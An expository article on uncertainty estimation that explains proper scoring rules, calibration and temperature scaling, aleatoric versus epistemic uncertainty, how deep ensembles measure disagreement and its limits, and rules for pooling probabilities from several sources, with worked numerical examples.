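# Uncertainty estimation when experts disagree and when data shift

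## Probabilities, calibration and the kinds of disagreement

Uncertainty estimation is the part of statistics and machine learning concerned with how confident we can be in a prediction. A weather service gives a 70% chance of rain, or a screening program gives a 5% chance that a mole is cancerous, and people use these probabilities to decide whether to carry an umbrella or book a biopsy. A source is any person or model that supplies such a probability, or a label for a model to learn from. Many decisions draw on several sources, which often disagree. For example, doctors read the same scan differently, and two copies of one neural network can give different answers to the same question. Changing data make this worse, because a source that was reliable on last year's cases may not be reliable on this year's.

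### Scoring a probability

A predictive distribution assigns a probability to every possible outcome, and the probabilities add up to one. For a yes-or-no event, it is a single number, p. One outcome can hardly show that p is wrong, since a day with a 70% chance of rain may still be dry. Statisticians therefore score forecasts over many cases. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit Glenn Brier with the first attempt, in 1950, at a score that a dishonest forecaster could not game.

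The Brier score is the squared gap between the forecast and what happened, (p − y)², where y is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. A 70% forecast of rain scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. Log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the forecast probability of the actual outcome, which is 0.36 if it rains and 1.20 if it stays dry. Lower is better on both. The two scores differ most when a forecaster calls an event impossible and it happens, because the Brier score is then 1 and the log loss is infinite.

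Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Suppose someone believes that the chance of rain is 70% and considers reporting p. The expected Brier score is 0.7(1 − p)² + 0.3p², which rearranges to (p − 0.7)² + 0.21. This is lowest when they report 70%, and reporting 90% instead adds 0.04.

The 0.21 remains even if the forecaster is honest, and it is one natural measure of how uncertain the forecast is. For log loss, the corresponding remainder is the entropy, −Σ p log p, which is the log loss a forecaster should expect if their probabilities are right. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) generalizes this idea by defining uncertainty as the loss one expects after acting as well as one's beliefs allow. Entropy is zero for a certain forecast and highest when all outcomes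 are equally likely (0.69 for an even chance between two). It is computed from the forecast alone, without any outcomes, so a forecast with low entropy can still be badly wrong.

### Calibration

Stated probabilities are calibrated when they match observed frequencies. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, of which 80 should be correct.

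The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, we sort predictions into groups of similar confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each group by its size. Suppose a model makes 100 diagnoses. It has 90% confidence in 60 of them, of which 48 (80%) are correct, so it is overconfident in this group by 10 percentage points. It has 60% confidence in the other 40, of which 24 (60%) are correct, so this group has no gap. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

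ECE is one of 82 calibration metrics that Lane (2025) counts in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*. It is usually computed only for the top-ranked label, so a classifier can score well while its probabilities for the less likely labels are wrong. Lane points out that this matters when one of the unlikely outcomes is the dangerous one.

A larger weakness is that a forecaster can be perfectly calibrated while knowing nothing about the day in question. Suppose it rains in a town on 60 days out of 200. Forecaster A says 30% every morning. Forecaster B looks at the sky and says 90% on 50 of the days, of which 45 are wet, and 10% on the other 150, of which 15 are wet. Both are perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero, but A's forecasts don't help anyone choose which days to carry an umbrella. Proper scores do separate the two. A has an average Brier score of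 0.21 and a log loss of 0.61, while B has 0.09 and 0.33. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, describe predictions like A's as "perfectly calibrated but uninformative."

*Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) splits a proper score into calibration error and refinement error. Calibration error is the loss that the best possible relabelling of the stated probabilities would remove. Refinement error is the loss that remains because the forecasts do not separate the cases well enough. ECE measures only calibration error. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) compared recalibration methods over nearly 2,000 experiments and found that methods that sort predictions into bins ranked well on ECE but often made the Brier score worse.

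### Temperature scaling

Guo and colleagues drew attention to calibration in deep learning by showing that accurate networks could be badly calibrated. A 110-layer network that sorted small photographs into 100 categories had an ECE of 16.5%, mostly from overconfidence. Their explanation was that once a network classifies nearly all its training cases correctly, training can lower the log loss further only by raising the network's confidence. According to *Rethinking Early Stopping*, large models trained with a single pass over a huge dataset are often well calibrated, but tend to become less so when developers fine-tune them for a particular task.

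The standard way to correct miscalibration is temperature scaling, which uses a single positive number T, the temperature. A network first produces one raw score per class, forming a vector z. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each and dividing by the total. Temperature scaling divides every score by T before this step, so the output is softmax(z/T). With raw scores of 4, 2 and 0, the probabilities are about 87%, 12% and 2%. With T = 2 they are about 67%, 24% and 9%. Raising T increases the entropy of the probabilities but never changes the order of the classes, so accuracy stays the same.

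To find T, one runs the trained network, unchanged, on labelled cases held out from training and picks the value that gives the lowest log loss. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that at this T, the average entropy of the rescaled predictions equals their log loss on the held-out cases, so the predictions are, on average, as uncertain as their performance on those cases warrants. The paper also points out that if the held-out set is so small that the network makes no mistakes on it, T falls to zero and every prediction becomes certain.

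On the 110-layer network, temperature scaling cut the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%. It is still the common baseline, but in *CalArena*'s ranking for problems with three or more classes, at least five other methods rank above it on average. The top one is a related but more flexible method with carefully tuned penalties against overfitting. Temperature scaling adjusts every input by the same number, so it cannot correct a model that is overconfident about some patients and underconfident about others. Guo and colleagues also assume that the training, held-out and future cases all come from the same distribution.

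### Two kinds of uncertainty, two kinds of shift

Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing the process that generates the data, while aleatoric uncertainty remains even when that process is known. A commuter who is new to a bus route has epistemic uncertainty about how often the bus runs late, which she could resolve by watching it for a few weeks. Once she knows that it is late one day in five, she still has aleatoric uncertainty about whether it will be late tomorrow.

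The line between them depends on what information is considered. If the commuter gets live traffic data, some of what looked like chance becomes predictable. *JUCAL* (2026) notes more generally that measuring additional features can reduce uncertainty that seemed irreducible. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) observes that even with a coin toss, the textbook case of chance, someone who knew the coin's full physical state could beat even odds.

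Many papers define epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data would remove. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, gives a simple counterexample with two types of cases. Labels for type A are fair coin flips, while all type B cases share one label, set by a hidden fact. If every training case is type A, a million more type A cases leave the type B label at fifty-fifty, but one labelled type B case settles it. The uncertainty about type B is epistemic because it comes from missing knowledge, yet more of the same data will never reduce it.

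Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are also hard to measure separately. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, imagine a learner with only two hypotheses left, that an event is certain or that it is impossible. The learner's epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if it is defined as disagreement among the remaining hypotheses, but close to its minimum if it is defined as the number of them. They also cite experiments in which estimates of the two uncertainties had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999 across many methods. The distinction is useful for thinking about what would reduce a doubt, but the separate figures that software reports for each kind deserve more suspicion.

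Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. In covariate shift, the inputs change but their relation to outcomes stays the same. For example, a clinic that has mostly treated students starts to see older people after a retirement home opens next door, but patients of a given age with given symptoms are as likely to have each illness as before. In concept shift, the relation between inputs and outcomes changes. For example, after a new virus arrives, the same cough and fever in the same patient point to a different illness than they did a year ago.

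Concept shift can make even a perfect set of probabilities wrong. Covariate shift can spoil calibration even when the relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same. Suppose a model assigns a 30% risk of illness to every patient in two equally large groups, whose true rates are 20% and 40%. The model is calibrated across the two groups together because the errors cancel. If the clinic later sees only the second group, 40% of the patients given a 30% risk will fall ill. Probabilities that are calibrated on one population may therefore be miscalibrated on another.

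### Three situations that share a name

"Disagreement" covers at least three situations, which differ in what would end them.

Copies of one model can disagree. Five copies of a neural network trained on the same data, with only the random starting point and the order of the cases changed, will give somewhat different probabilities. A deep ensemble averages these probabilities. No copy has evidence that the others lack. Where they differ, the data may not settle the question, or the difference may come only from the randomness of training. More data usually narrows the gap if it is the right kind; in Young's example, only type B cases help. Agreement is weak evidence here too, because Young proves that under some training regimes the spread between copies shrinks to zero while the underlying question remains far from settled.

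Experts can disagree about how to label the same case. Two radiologists may look at one scan, and one calls the lump malignant and the other benign. A biopsy may settle the matter. No such test exists for two content moderators who disagree about whether a joke is insulting, but it might help to specify who would be insulted and which rule applies. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, give the example of asking "What is the capital of this country?" without naming the country, which even a perfect model could not answer. Kirchhof and colleagues reply, in effect, that a chatbot can remove this seemingly irreducible uncertainty by asking which country is meant. Some cases, though, still have more than one defensible label under any reasonable rule. Hiring more annotators then gives a better estimate of how opinion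 divides but cannot establish a single right answer.

Forecasters can disagree because they hold different evidence. *Combining Forecasts Using Ensemble Learning* (2017) goes so far as to treat it as a requirement of logic that two forecasters with the same information give the same forecast. That seems too strong for people, and *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) allows that forecasters with access to the same facts may choose to use different ones. Either way, both can be calibrated and still differ. Guo, Li and Mu (2026), in *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts*, construct a striking case with two calibrated rain forecasters:

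| Part of the period | Forecaster 1 | Forecaster 2 | Average forecast | Share of days with rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Middle third | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Last third | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |

It rains two days in three when the forecasters disagree and never when they agree on 1/3. Calibration alone determines the last column. Forecaster 2 is right about the first third of the days and forecaster 1 is right about the last, so the middle third must be dry for their remaining forecasts to come true one time in three. The two forecasts together carry more information than either one alone. Their average still separates the wet thirds from the dry one, but as a probability it is too low when the forecasters disagree and too high when they agree. The example is extreme, as its inventors say, and in most cases calibration is consistent with several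 explanations.

The obvious way to resolve this kind of disagreement is to share the evidence, but that is often impossible. The evidence may be confidential or too large to pass on, so the person combining the forecasts receives only the probabilities. The outcome may not settle the dispute either. If one forecaster gave a 70% chance of rain and another gave 40%, and it rained, the first gets a better score, but the rain does not refute either forecast.

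The two numbers alone, 70% and 40%, don't show which of these situations produced them. If they differ only because two otherwise identical networks had different random starting points, a simple average is probably better than either. If they reflect a real division of opinion over an ambiguous case, or two separate pieces of evidence, the average may hide what a decision-maker most needs to know. If the networks diverge because the patient is unlike anyone in the training data, it may be sensible to get another test or a human opinion before acting on any number. Evaluating a method that combines sources therefore means checking whether it treats disagreement as noise to average away, information to keep, or a warning to act on, and whether the situation justifies that treatment.

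## How deep ensembles turn disagreement into uncertainty

A deep ensemble averages the probabilities from several copies of a network to reduce noise, and uses the differences between the copies as a sign that a prediction may be unreliable. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) proposed the method in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* as a simpler alternative to Bayesian neural networks, which replace each weight with a probability distribution over its possible values. Exact calculation with these networks is infeasible, and the usual approximations were slow and awkward to program. An ensemble only requires repeating ordinary training a few times.

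### Training and averaging the copies

To build an ensemble, one picks a network design and a number of copies, M, for which the recommended default is five. Each copy starts from its own random weights and trains on the full dataset, in its own random order, to minimize a proper score such as log loss. The copies never interact, so they can train in parallel. For a new input x, each copy gives every label y a probability, and the ensemble's forecast is the simple average:

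p̄(y | x) = (1/M) Σₘ pₘ(y | x)

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also tried an optional step, adversarial training, in which each network trains on additional inputs altered slightly to raise its loss. The benefit tended to shrink as they added networks.

Many older ensemble methods trained each member on its own random sample of the data. A sample of N cases drawn with replacement from a set of N contains only about 63% of the distinct cases, and the networks did worse when trained on such samples than on the full set. Random starting weights made the networks differ enough, because training a neural network can lead to many different solutions.

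Averaging the copies' forecasts improves them. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, a single network misclassified 22.2% of the test images, five networks together 19.1%, and ten 18.7%. Log loss fell from 0.96 to 0.81 and then to 0.79, so most of the gain came from the first five copies.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained networks to recognize handwritten digits and then showed them letters. No digit is the right answer for a letter, so a sensible forecaster would spread its probability over all ten. As the ensemble grew, the entropy of its averaged forecast rose on the letters and stayed low on the digits. The members agreed most on the letter "I", which looks like a 1. Agreement therefore showed only that an image resembled the training data, and the image could still be a letter.

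### Splitting the uncertainty in two

The entropy of the averaged forecast, H(p̄), measures the ensemble's total uncertainty. Some of this is already present in the individual members, and the average of their own entropies measures that part. What remains is the disagreement, D:

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ) + D

Writing out the entropies shows why D deserves its name. Let pₘₖ be the probability that member m gives to label k, and p̄ₖ the average over members. Since p̄ₖ is the mean of the pₘₖ, the total entropy −Σₖ p̄ₖ log p̄ₖ equals −(1/M) Σₘ Σₖ pₘₖ log p̄ₖ. Subtracting the average member entropy leaves

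D = (1/M) Σₘ Σₖ pₘₖ log(pₘₖ / p̄ₖ)

The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of member m from the average. It is the expected extra log loss from using the average instead of member m's forecast if member m's probabilities were the true ones. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two forecasts are identical, so D is zero only when all members agree exactly. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, describes D as mutual information, which is how much learning which member to believe would reduce one's uncertainty about the label, on average.

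A second version of the split uses squares instead of logarithms. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, define a quadratic uncertainty, U(p) = 1 − Σₖ pₖ², which is zero for a certain forecast and highest when all labels are equally likely. The variance of the members' probabilities for label k is the mean of their squares minus the square of their mean. Adding this up over the labels gives

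U(p̄) = (1/M) Σₘ U(pₘ) + Σₖ Var(pₖ)

so here the disagreement is simply the variance between members, summed over labels.

Suppose two ensembles, each made of two networks, forecast a yes-or-no event. In the first ensemble, one network gives the event a 90% probability and the other gives it 10%. In the second, both networks give it 50%. The entropies below are in bits (logarithms to base 2), so an even chance has an entropy of 1 bit, or 0.69 with natural logarithms.

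| | Members at 90% and 10% | Both members at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged forecast | 50% | 50% |
| Total entropy | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Average member entropy | 0.47 bits | 1 bit |
| Disagreement, entropy form | 0.53 bits | 0 |
| Total quadratic uncertainty | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Average member quadratic uncertainty | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| Disagreement, variance form | 0.32 | 0 |

Anyone who receives only the averaged forecast cannot tell these ensembles apart. Scoring the forecasts does not help either, since two forecasts of 50% get the same Brier score and the same log loss whatever happens. Suppose the ensembles forecast whether a mole is cancerous. In the first ensemble, each network gives a fairly confident forecast, but chance differences in training determine whether it is for or against cancer. In the second, both networks put the probability at 50%. The doctor can see this difference only if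 the ensemble reports its disagreement alongside its average.

The same idea works for predicting a number. If each network forecasts a temperature with a mean and a variance, the total variance is the average of the members' variances plus the variance of their means. Two networks that forecast 10°C and 14°C, each with a variance of 1, combine into a forecast of 12°C with a variance of 1 + 4 = 5.

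Researchers commonly read the members' average uncertainty as aleatoric and their disagreement as epistemic. They reason that each trained member is one possible explanation of the training data, so members can disagree where data are scarce. With plentiful data, their predicted probabilities have to match, and any remaining uncertainty comes from the process itself. This interpretation would be exactly right if the members were random draws from the correct Bayesian distribution over networks, but different random starts may not produce anything like such draws.

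### What the spread responds to

If disagreement marks unfamiliar inputs, it should be higher on shifted data than on familiar data, even where the individual members are equally unsure. To test this, Abe and colleagues trained five copies each of ten network designs on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and of three designs on ImageNet. They compared the networks' predictions on ordinary test images with those on shifted images, which included newly collected photographs, photographs from another source, and images with added blur or fog.

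Disagreement was higher on the shifted images. But when the researchers compared ordinary and shifted images with the same average member uncertainty, disagreement was almost identical. Any remaining difference was a few percentage points, statistically insignificant, or both. The shifted sets contained more images with high uncertainty in each network's own predictions, and disagreement rose with that uncertainty. Abe and colleagues also show that exact Bayesian calculation does give more variance on shifted inputs after accounting for noise, so the ensemble members were not behaving like draws from a Bayesian distribution.

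This is strong evidence against treating the spread as a separate detector of unfamiliarity, at least for shifts of this type. All the shifted images still belonged to categories the networks had learned, so the comparison doesn't settle what happens with new categories, like the letters shown to the digit networks.

The variance between members measures exactly how much averaging helps. For any input, it equals the members' average Brier score minus the ensemble's Brier score. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025), which applies deep ensembles to El Niño forecasts, points out that one can therefore compute this improvement before the outcome is known. For a yes-or-no event, the Brier score used here adds the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles the score for a single label. If the members predict 90% and 10% and the event occurs, they score 0.02 and 1.62, an average of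 0.82. The ensemble predicts 50% and scores 0.50. The difference is 0.32, the variance in the table, and it is the same if the event does not occur.

The identity compares the ensemble with its members, not with the truth. If the networks all make the same mistake, their predictions have no spread, and averaging them does not reduce the error.

Training a larger network can also improve on a small one, and Abe and colleagues compared this approach with ensembling image by image. An ensemble of four small networks and a single network four times as wide had nearly the same Brier score, about 0.084 on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and 0.210 on newly collected ones. Both also improved on a single small network for largely the same images. Their improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on the ordinary images and 0.76 on the new ones, about what one would expect between two equally good ensembles. High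 disagreement thus identified images on which a larger network would do better, so it reflected the network's size as much as missing data. Abe and colleagues still recommend ensembles as a dependable way to improve forecasts, since it can be hard to train one large network to the same standard.

Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, prove a version of this result for a simplified network in which only the last layer is trained, the earlier part stays random, and there are more units than training cases. They show that the average of infinitely many such models, each trained to fit the data exactly, is the same function as one infinitely wide model. Variance is the expected squared distance from the average, so the variance between members is the expected squared difference between a member's prediction and the infinitely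 wide model's.

Whether this also measures uncertainty depends on the random units. If their outputs follow a Gaussian distribution, the variance is proportional to that of a Gaussian process, a standard Bayesian model whose uncertainty grows with distance from its data. With the units that real networks commonly use, the two variances can differ substantially from one input to the next. The proof does not cover networks that train all their layers, but in Dern and colleagues' experiments, ensembles of such networks also did about as well as one large model with the same total number of weights.

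The size of the reported disagreement also depends on what counts as a member of the ensemble. Suppose four networks put the probability of an event at 90%, 10%, 90% and 10%. Their disagreement is 0.53 bits. If we pair each 90% with a 10% and treat each pair's average as a single member, both members are at 50% and the disagreement is zero, even though the networks and the final forecast are unchanged. Kirsch grouped 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10 in this way and tested them on photographs of house numbers. The disagreement between groups shrank as the groups grew.

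Kirsch suggests that a single wide network may already act like many smaller ones averaged together, which would make copies of large networks agree more. In tests with digit classifiers, disagreement fell as the networks got wider, while accuracy barely changed. Yet disagreement separated digits from pictures of clothing slightly better in the wider networks. Kirsch says internal averaging is only one possible explanation. Whatever the cause, a disagreement of 0.1 bits may mean different things for a small network and a large one, even if both rank inputs in a sensible order.

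### A coin that more training cannot reveal

None of these experiments compares the spread with a known correct value for the epistemic uncertainty. Young's example from the previous section makes that comparison possible. A model trains only on type A cases, whose labels are independent coin flips, and must then forecast the label J that all type B cases share. We assume that a single hidden coin toss set J.

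The right forecast is 50%, with an entropy of one bit. Anyone who knew J would have no uncertainty left, so the entropy split counts the whole bit as epistemic, even though only a type B label can remove it. Young concludes that whether uncertainty can be reduced depends on how the data are collected. A system that responds to high epistemic uncertainty by gathering more of the same cases could spend its whole budget on type A.

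If type B labels instead match J only 90% of the time, someone who knew J would forecast 90% or 10%, and someone who did not should still forecast 50%. The epistemic part is then 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits, the same as for the earlier pair of networks that forecast 90% and 10%. An ensemble in which half the members assumed heads and half assumed tails would have exactly the right average forecast and the right amount of disagreement.

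Young's collapse theorem shows that successful training can eliminate this disagreement. It applies most naturally to models that learn from many datasets, each with its own hidden coin, and then take a new dataset as input. Log loss rewards such a model for forecasting 50% on type B, because heads and tails are equally common across the datasets. Every copy that trains well ends up at 50%, so the spread goes to zero, but the true epistemic uncertainty stays at 0.53 bits.

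The theorem has three conditions. First, the network must be able to represent the best forecast, which must be unique. Second, training must approach that forecast from any random start as it gets more resources. Third, the measure of spread must be bounded, change continuously with the forecasts, and equal zero when the members agree. Both the entropy and the variance forms meet this third condition. In an experiment with eight small networks, the measured disagreement fell from 0.33 bits early in training to 0.0005 bits after 3,000 times as much training. The ensemble would still pass a calibration test, because 50% is the correct forecast.

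The inflation theorem covers the opposite case, in which many different settings of a model's weights fit the training data perfectly. Suppose a model with two weights predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its only training case has x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 and the answer 3. Training moves w₁ to 3 but leaves w₂ at its random starting value, because w₂ doesn't affect the prediction when x₂ = 0. For a new input with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, each ensemble member predicts its own starting value of w₂. If the starting values have standard deviation α, the variance between members' predictions is α².

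Young proves the general formula for linear models with more weights than training cases, noiseless answers, and gradual training on squared error. The ensemble's variance at an input x is α²‖Px‖², where α is the scale of the starting weights and Px is the part of x in directions no training case covers. If the true weights came from a normal distribution with standard deviation τ, the correct Bayesian variance would be τ²‖Px‖², so the ensemble's variance is (α/τ)² times the correct value. Doubling α, which has nothing to do with the data, quadruples the reported uncertainty. Ensembles of 256 models, each with 60 weights and trained on 20 cases, matched the formula with a median error of 1.9%.

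Young concludes from both theorems that disagreement tracks the training procedure instead of the epistemic uncertainty. That is somewhat too strong for the inflation theorem. The ensemble's variance and the correct Bayesian variance share the factor ‖Px‖², so under that normal distribution of true weights the spread still ranks inputs correctly, although its size is arbitrary. Under the collapse theorem, the spread is zero everywhere, so it can't rank inputs at all.

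An ordinary deep ensemble may not satisfy either theorem's conditions. Its members are nonlinear, learn from one dataset, often with noisy labels, and usually stop training before they have fully converged. Young describes practical ensembles as lying between the two regimes but does not prove where, so how informative their spread is has to be tested for each kind of network.

*Nothing to Disagree About* (2026) studied networks that predict the physical effects of moving a block. In familiar situations, disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.56 with the error one step ahead, but only 0.22 by the fifteenth step. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) studied networks for linked data, such as sensors along connected roads. The ensemble members barely disagreed even under covariate shift, where their errors grew, and the ensemble improved log loss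 by less than 3%. The paper's explanation is that these networks converge to very similar functions from any random start. On one traffic dataset, a Gaussian process with far more epistemic uncertainty had a better log loss, so the ensemble's lack of disagreement was a real shortcoming.

### Cheaper ensembles whose members hardly differ

Training, storing and running five networks takes about five times as much computation and memory as one. BatchEnsemble, which Wen, Tran and Ba introduced in 2020, avoids most of this increase by sharing weights. Each layer has one grid of weights that all members use. Each member also has two short lists of its own, with one number per row and one per column, and multiplies each shared weight by the numbers for that weight's row and column. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, four separate networks need 4 million weights, while a four-member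 BatchEnsemble needs 1,008,000.

*Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues, 2026) compares BatchEnsemble with a deep ensemble and Monte Carlo dropout on CIFAR-10. Monte Carlo dropout runs one network several times, each time with a random selection of its units switched off. The table gives the entropy form of disagreement.

| Test images | Deep ensemble | Monte Carlo dropout | BatchEnsemble |
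|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CIFAR-10 | 0.037 | 0.022 | 0.002 |
| Heavily corrupted CIFAR-10 | 0.176 | 0.088 | 0.008 |
| House numbers | 0.277 | 0.122 | 0.010 |

BatchEnsemble's members behaved almost identically, even on pictures of house numbers, which belong to none of the categories they had learned. Its calibration on ordinary images was also close to a single network's, with an ECE of 3.2%, compared with 3.4% for the single network and 0.7% for the deep ensemble. In a smaller test on handwritten digits, the members' weights were nearly identical. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) attributes this similarity to each member's adjustments being so small that updates to the shared weights outweigh them during training.

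Wen and colleagues had reported better results. Zamyatin and colleagues attributed most of the difference to scale, because the original study used larger networks and trained them for 250 to 375 passes through the data instead of 75. They did not test the larger setting.

Blørstad, Mostein and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble*, reached the opposite conclusion on tabular data and time series, where BatchEnsemble broadly matched deep ensembles on log loss and calibration. They suspect that image networks leave the members less room to differ because these networks reuse the same weights across the whole image. They acknowledge that this does not explain the result on digits, which came from a network that does not reuse weights in this way.

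The reported figures show that methods with similar scores can have very different spreads. On California housing data, both methods had a variance between members of 0.001 on familiar cases. On shifted cases it rose to 0.386 for the deep ensemble and 0.073 for BatchEnsemble, although both made errors of about the same size. Both methods predicted a total variance (0.417 and 0.111) far above the average squared error of about 0.03, so the deep ensemble's larger spread was not more accurate. On a dataset of vowel sounds, disagreement rose more in BatchEnsemble. A good score for the averaged forecast is therefore poor evidence that the spread is right, and anyone who plans to use the spread has to test it separately.

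### Two estimates that move together

If the entropy split separated aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty, many inputs would be high on one and low on the other. A blurred photograph of a common animal should produce high average uncertainty among the members but little disagreement, and a sharp photograph of something new should produce the reverse. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) tested this with twelve methods that produce a range of forecasts for each input, including deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout. On ImageNet, the rank correlation between the two estimates was between 0.78 and 0.99 for every method. On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve.

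Some of this correlation comes from the data. ImageNet has relatively few examples of ambiguous images, so networks' epistemic uncertainty is highest on the images that are hardest to label. Mucsányi and colleagues estimate that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45 and attribute the rest to how the methods split uncertainty. They tested only fully trained networks on two sets of photographs and note that models with little training data, whose epistemic uncertainty is further from converging, might behave differently.

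The result agrees with Abe and colleagues' finding that the spread between members closely follows the uncertainty of the individual members' predictions. It also suggests that the ensemble at 90% and 10% is mathematically possible but uncommon. When trained copies of a network disagree about a photograph, each copy's own prediction is usually uncertain too. The disagreement figure is then little help in deciding whether to collect more data or to accept that the case is ambiguous, which was the main reason for calculating it separately.

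Mucsányi and colleagues had more success with two unrelated measures. They estimated aleatoric uncertainty from the probabilities of a single ordinary network, and epistemic uncertainty with the Mahalanobis method, which measures how far an input lies from the training images in the network's internal representation. The two estimates had a correlation of only 0.15, and the Mahalanobis method was the best of 18 methods at recognizing corrupted images. But it was the only one trained on those corruptions, and its lead vanished when the researchers made them one step more severe.

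## Rules for combining probabilities from several sources

Averaging with equal weights is a natural choice for a deep ensemble, whose members are copies of one network trained on the same data. But doctors or weather models often draw on different evidence, and a simple average can then be far from the best combined probability. Statisticians call the general problem of combining probabilities opinion pooling. Koliander, El-Laham and colleagues (2022) review decades of work on it in *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* and find no pooling rule that is best for every purpose.

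### Arithmetic and geometric averages

The linear pool is a weighted arithmetic average. If source i gives outcome j the probability pᵢ(j) and has weight wᵢ, and the weights add up to one, the pooled probability is

p(j) = Σᵢ wᵢ pᵢ(j)

The logarithmic pool is a weighted geometric average, multiplied by a constant c that makes the probabilities add up to one:

p(j) = c Πᵢ pᵢ(j)^wᵢ

For a yes-or-no event with probability p, the logarithmic pool is easier to understand in terms of odds, p/(1 − p). It takes the geometric average of the sources' odds, which is the same as averaging their logarithms (the log-odds).

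The linear and logarithmic pools differ most when one source is nearly certain. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses*, a 2022 paper on the logarithmic pool, compares them on an example with two sources and two outcomes. One source gives the outcomes probabilities of 0.1% and 99.9%, and the other gives each 50%. With equal weights, the linear pool is about (25%, 75%) and the logarithmic pool is about (3%, 97%). The logarithmic pool takes the geometric average of the two sources' odds for the second outcome, 999 to 1 and 1 to 1, which is about 32 to 1.

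If the first source is calibrated, 99.9% reflects strong evidence, and 97% is the more sensible answer. If it is overconfident, the logarithmic pool inherits much of its error. In the extreme case, if one source gives an outcome zero probability, the pooled probability is also zero, whatever the other sources report.

*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) gives an example in which the linear pool clearly fails. A monster is hiding under one of three beds. One person looks under the first bed, sees nothing, and gives the three beds probabilities of 0.04%, 49.98% and 49.98%. Another looks under the second bed, sees nothing, and gives 49.98%, 0.04% and 49.98%. The monster is almost certainly under the third bed. The logarithmic pool gives that bed 94.6%. The linear pool gives it 49.98% with any weights, because both people gave it that probability.

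Each pool also has a matching score, on which it beats its sources' average by the same amount whatever the outcome. For the linear pool, including deep ensembles, this is the Brier score, and for the logarithmic pool it is log loss. In the example with 99.9% and 50%, the sources' average log loss is 0.35 if the predicted event happens and 3.80 if it doesn't. The logarithmic pool's loss is 0.03 or 3.48, which is 0.32 lower either way. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, extend this to a wide class of proper scores. Each score has its own pool, which gives the largest guaranteed improvement over picking a source at random.

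### Why no rule has every desirable property

Ideally, merging some outcomes should not change the combined probability of the others. Suppose one forecaster gives sun, cloud and rain probabilities of 60%, 36% and 4%, and another gives them 75%, 5% and 20%. The logarithmic pool gives 75%, 15% and 10%. If we first merge cloud and rain into "no sun", the logarithmic pool gives sun 68% instead of 75%. The linear pool gives sun 67.5% either way.

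Ideally, a pooling rule should also give the same result whether new evidence arrives before or after pooling. Suppose two doctors put the chance of an illness at 10% and 50%. Both then learn of a positive test result, which is nine times as likely in a sick patient as in a healthy one. Bayes' rule multiplies each doctor's odds by nine, so 10% becomes 50% and 50% becomes 90%, and the average is 70%. Averaging first gives 30%, which the test raises to 79%. The logarithmic pool gives 75% in either order, because multiplying every source's odds by nine also multiplies their geometric average by nine.

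The linear pool gives different answers depending on whether we average the doctors' probabilities before or after updating on the positive result. Averaging first treats each doctor's weight as the probability that the doctor is right. The positive result should then increase the second doctor's weight, because that doctor thought illness more likely. Averaging the updated probabilities with the old weights omits this change.

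*A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups* (Genest, 1984) shows that, under certain conditions, the logarithmic pool is the only rule that commutes with updating in this way. No useful rule both commutes with updating and gives the same result whether outcomes are merged before or after pooling. If a rule has the second property, we can merge all outcomes outside the event of interest, so the event's pooled probability can depend only on the probabilities the sources give it. The pooled probabilities of two mutually exclusive events must also add up to the pooled probability that one or the other occurs. With three or more outcomes, only weighted averages meet these requirements and respect unanimous opinions. But a weighted average commutes with updating only when one source has all the weight. In another paper, Genest also found that two appealing axioms lead to a rule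 that ignores every opinion but one.

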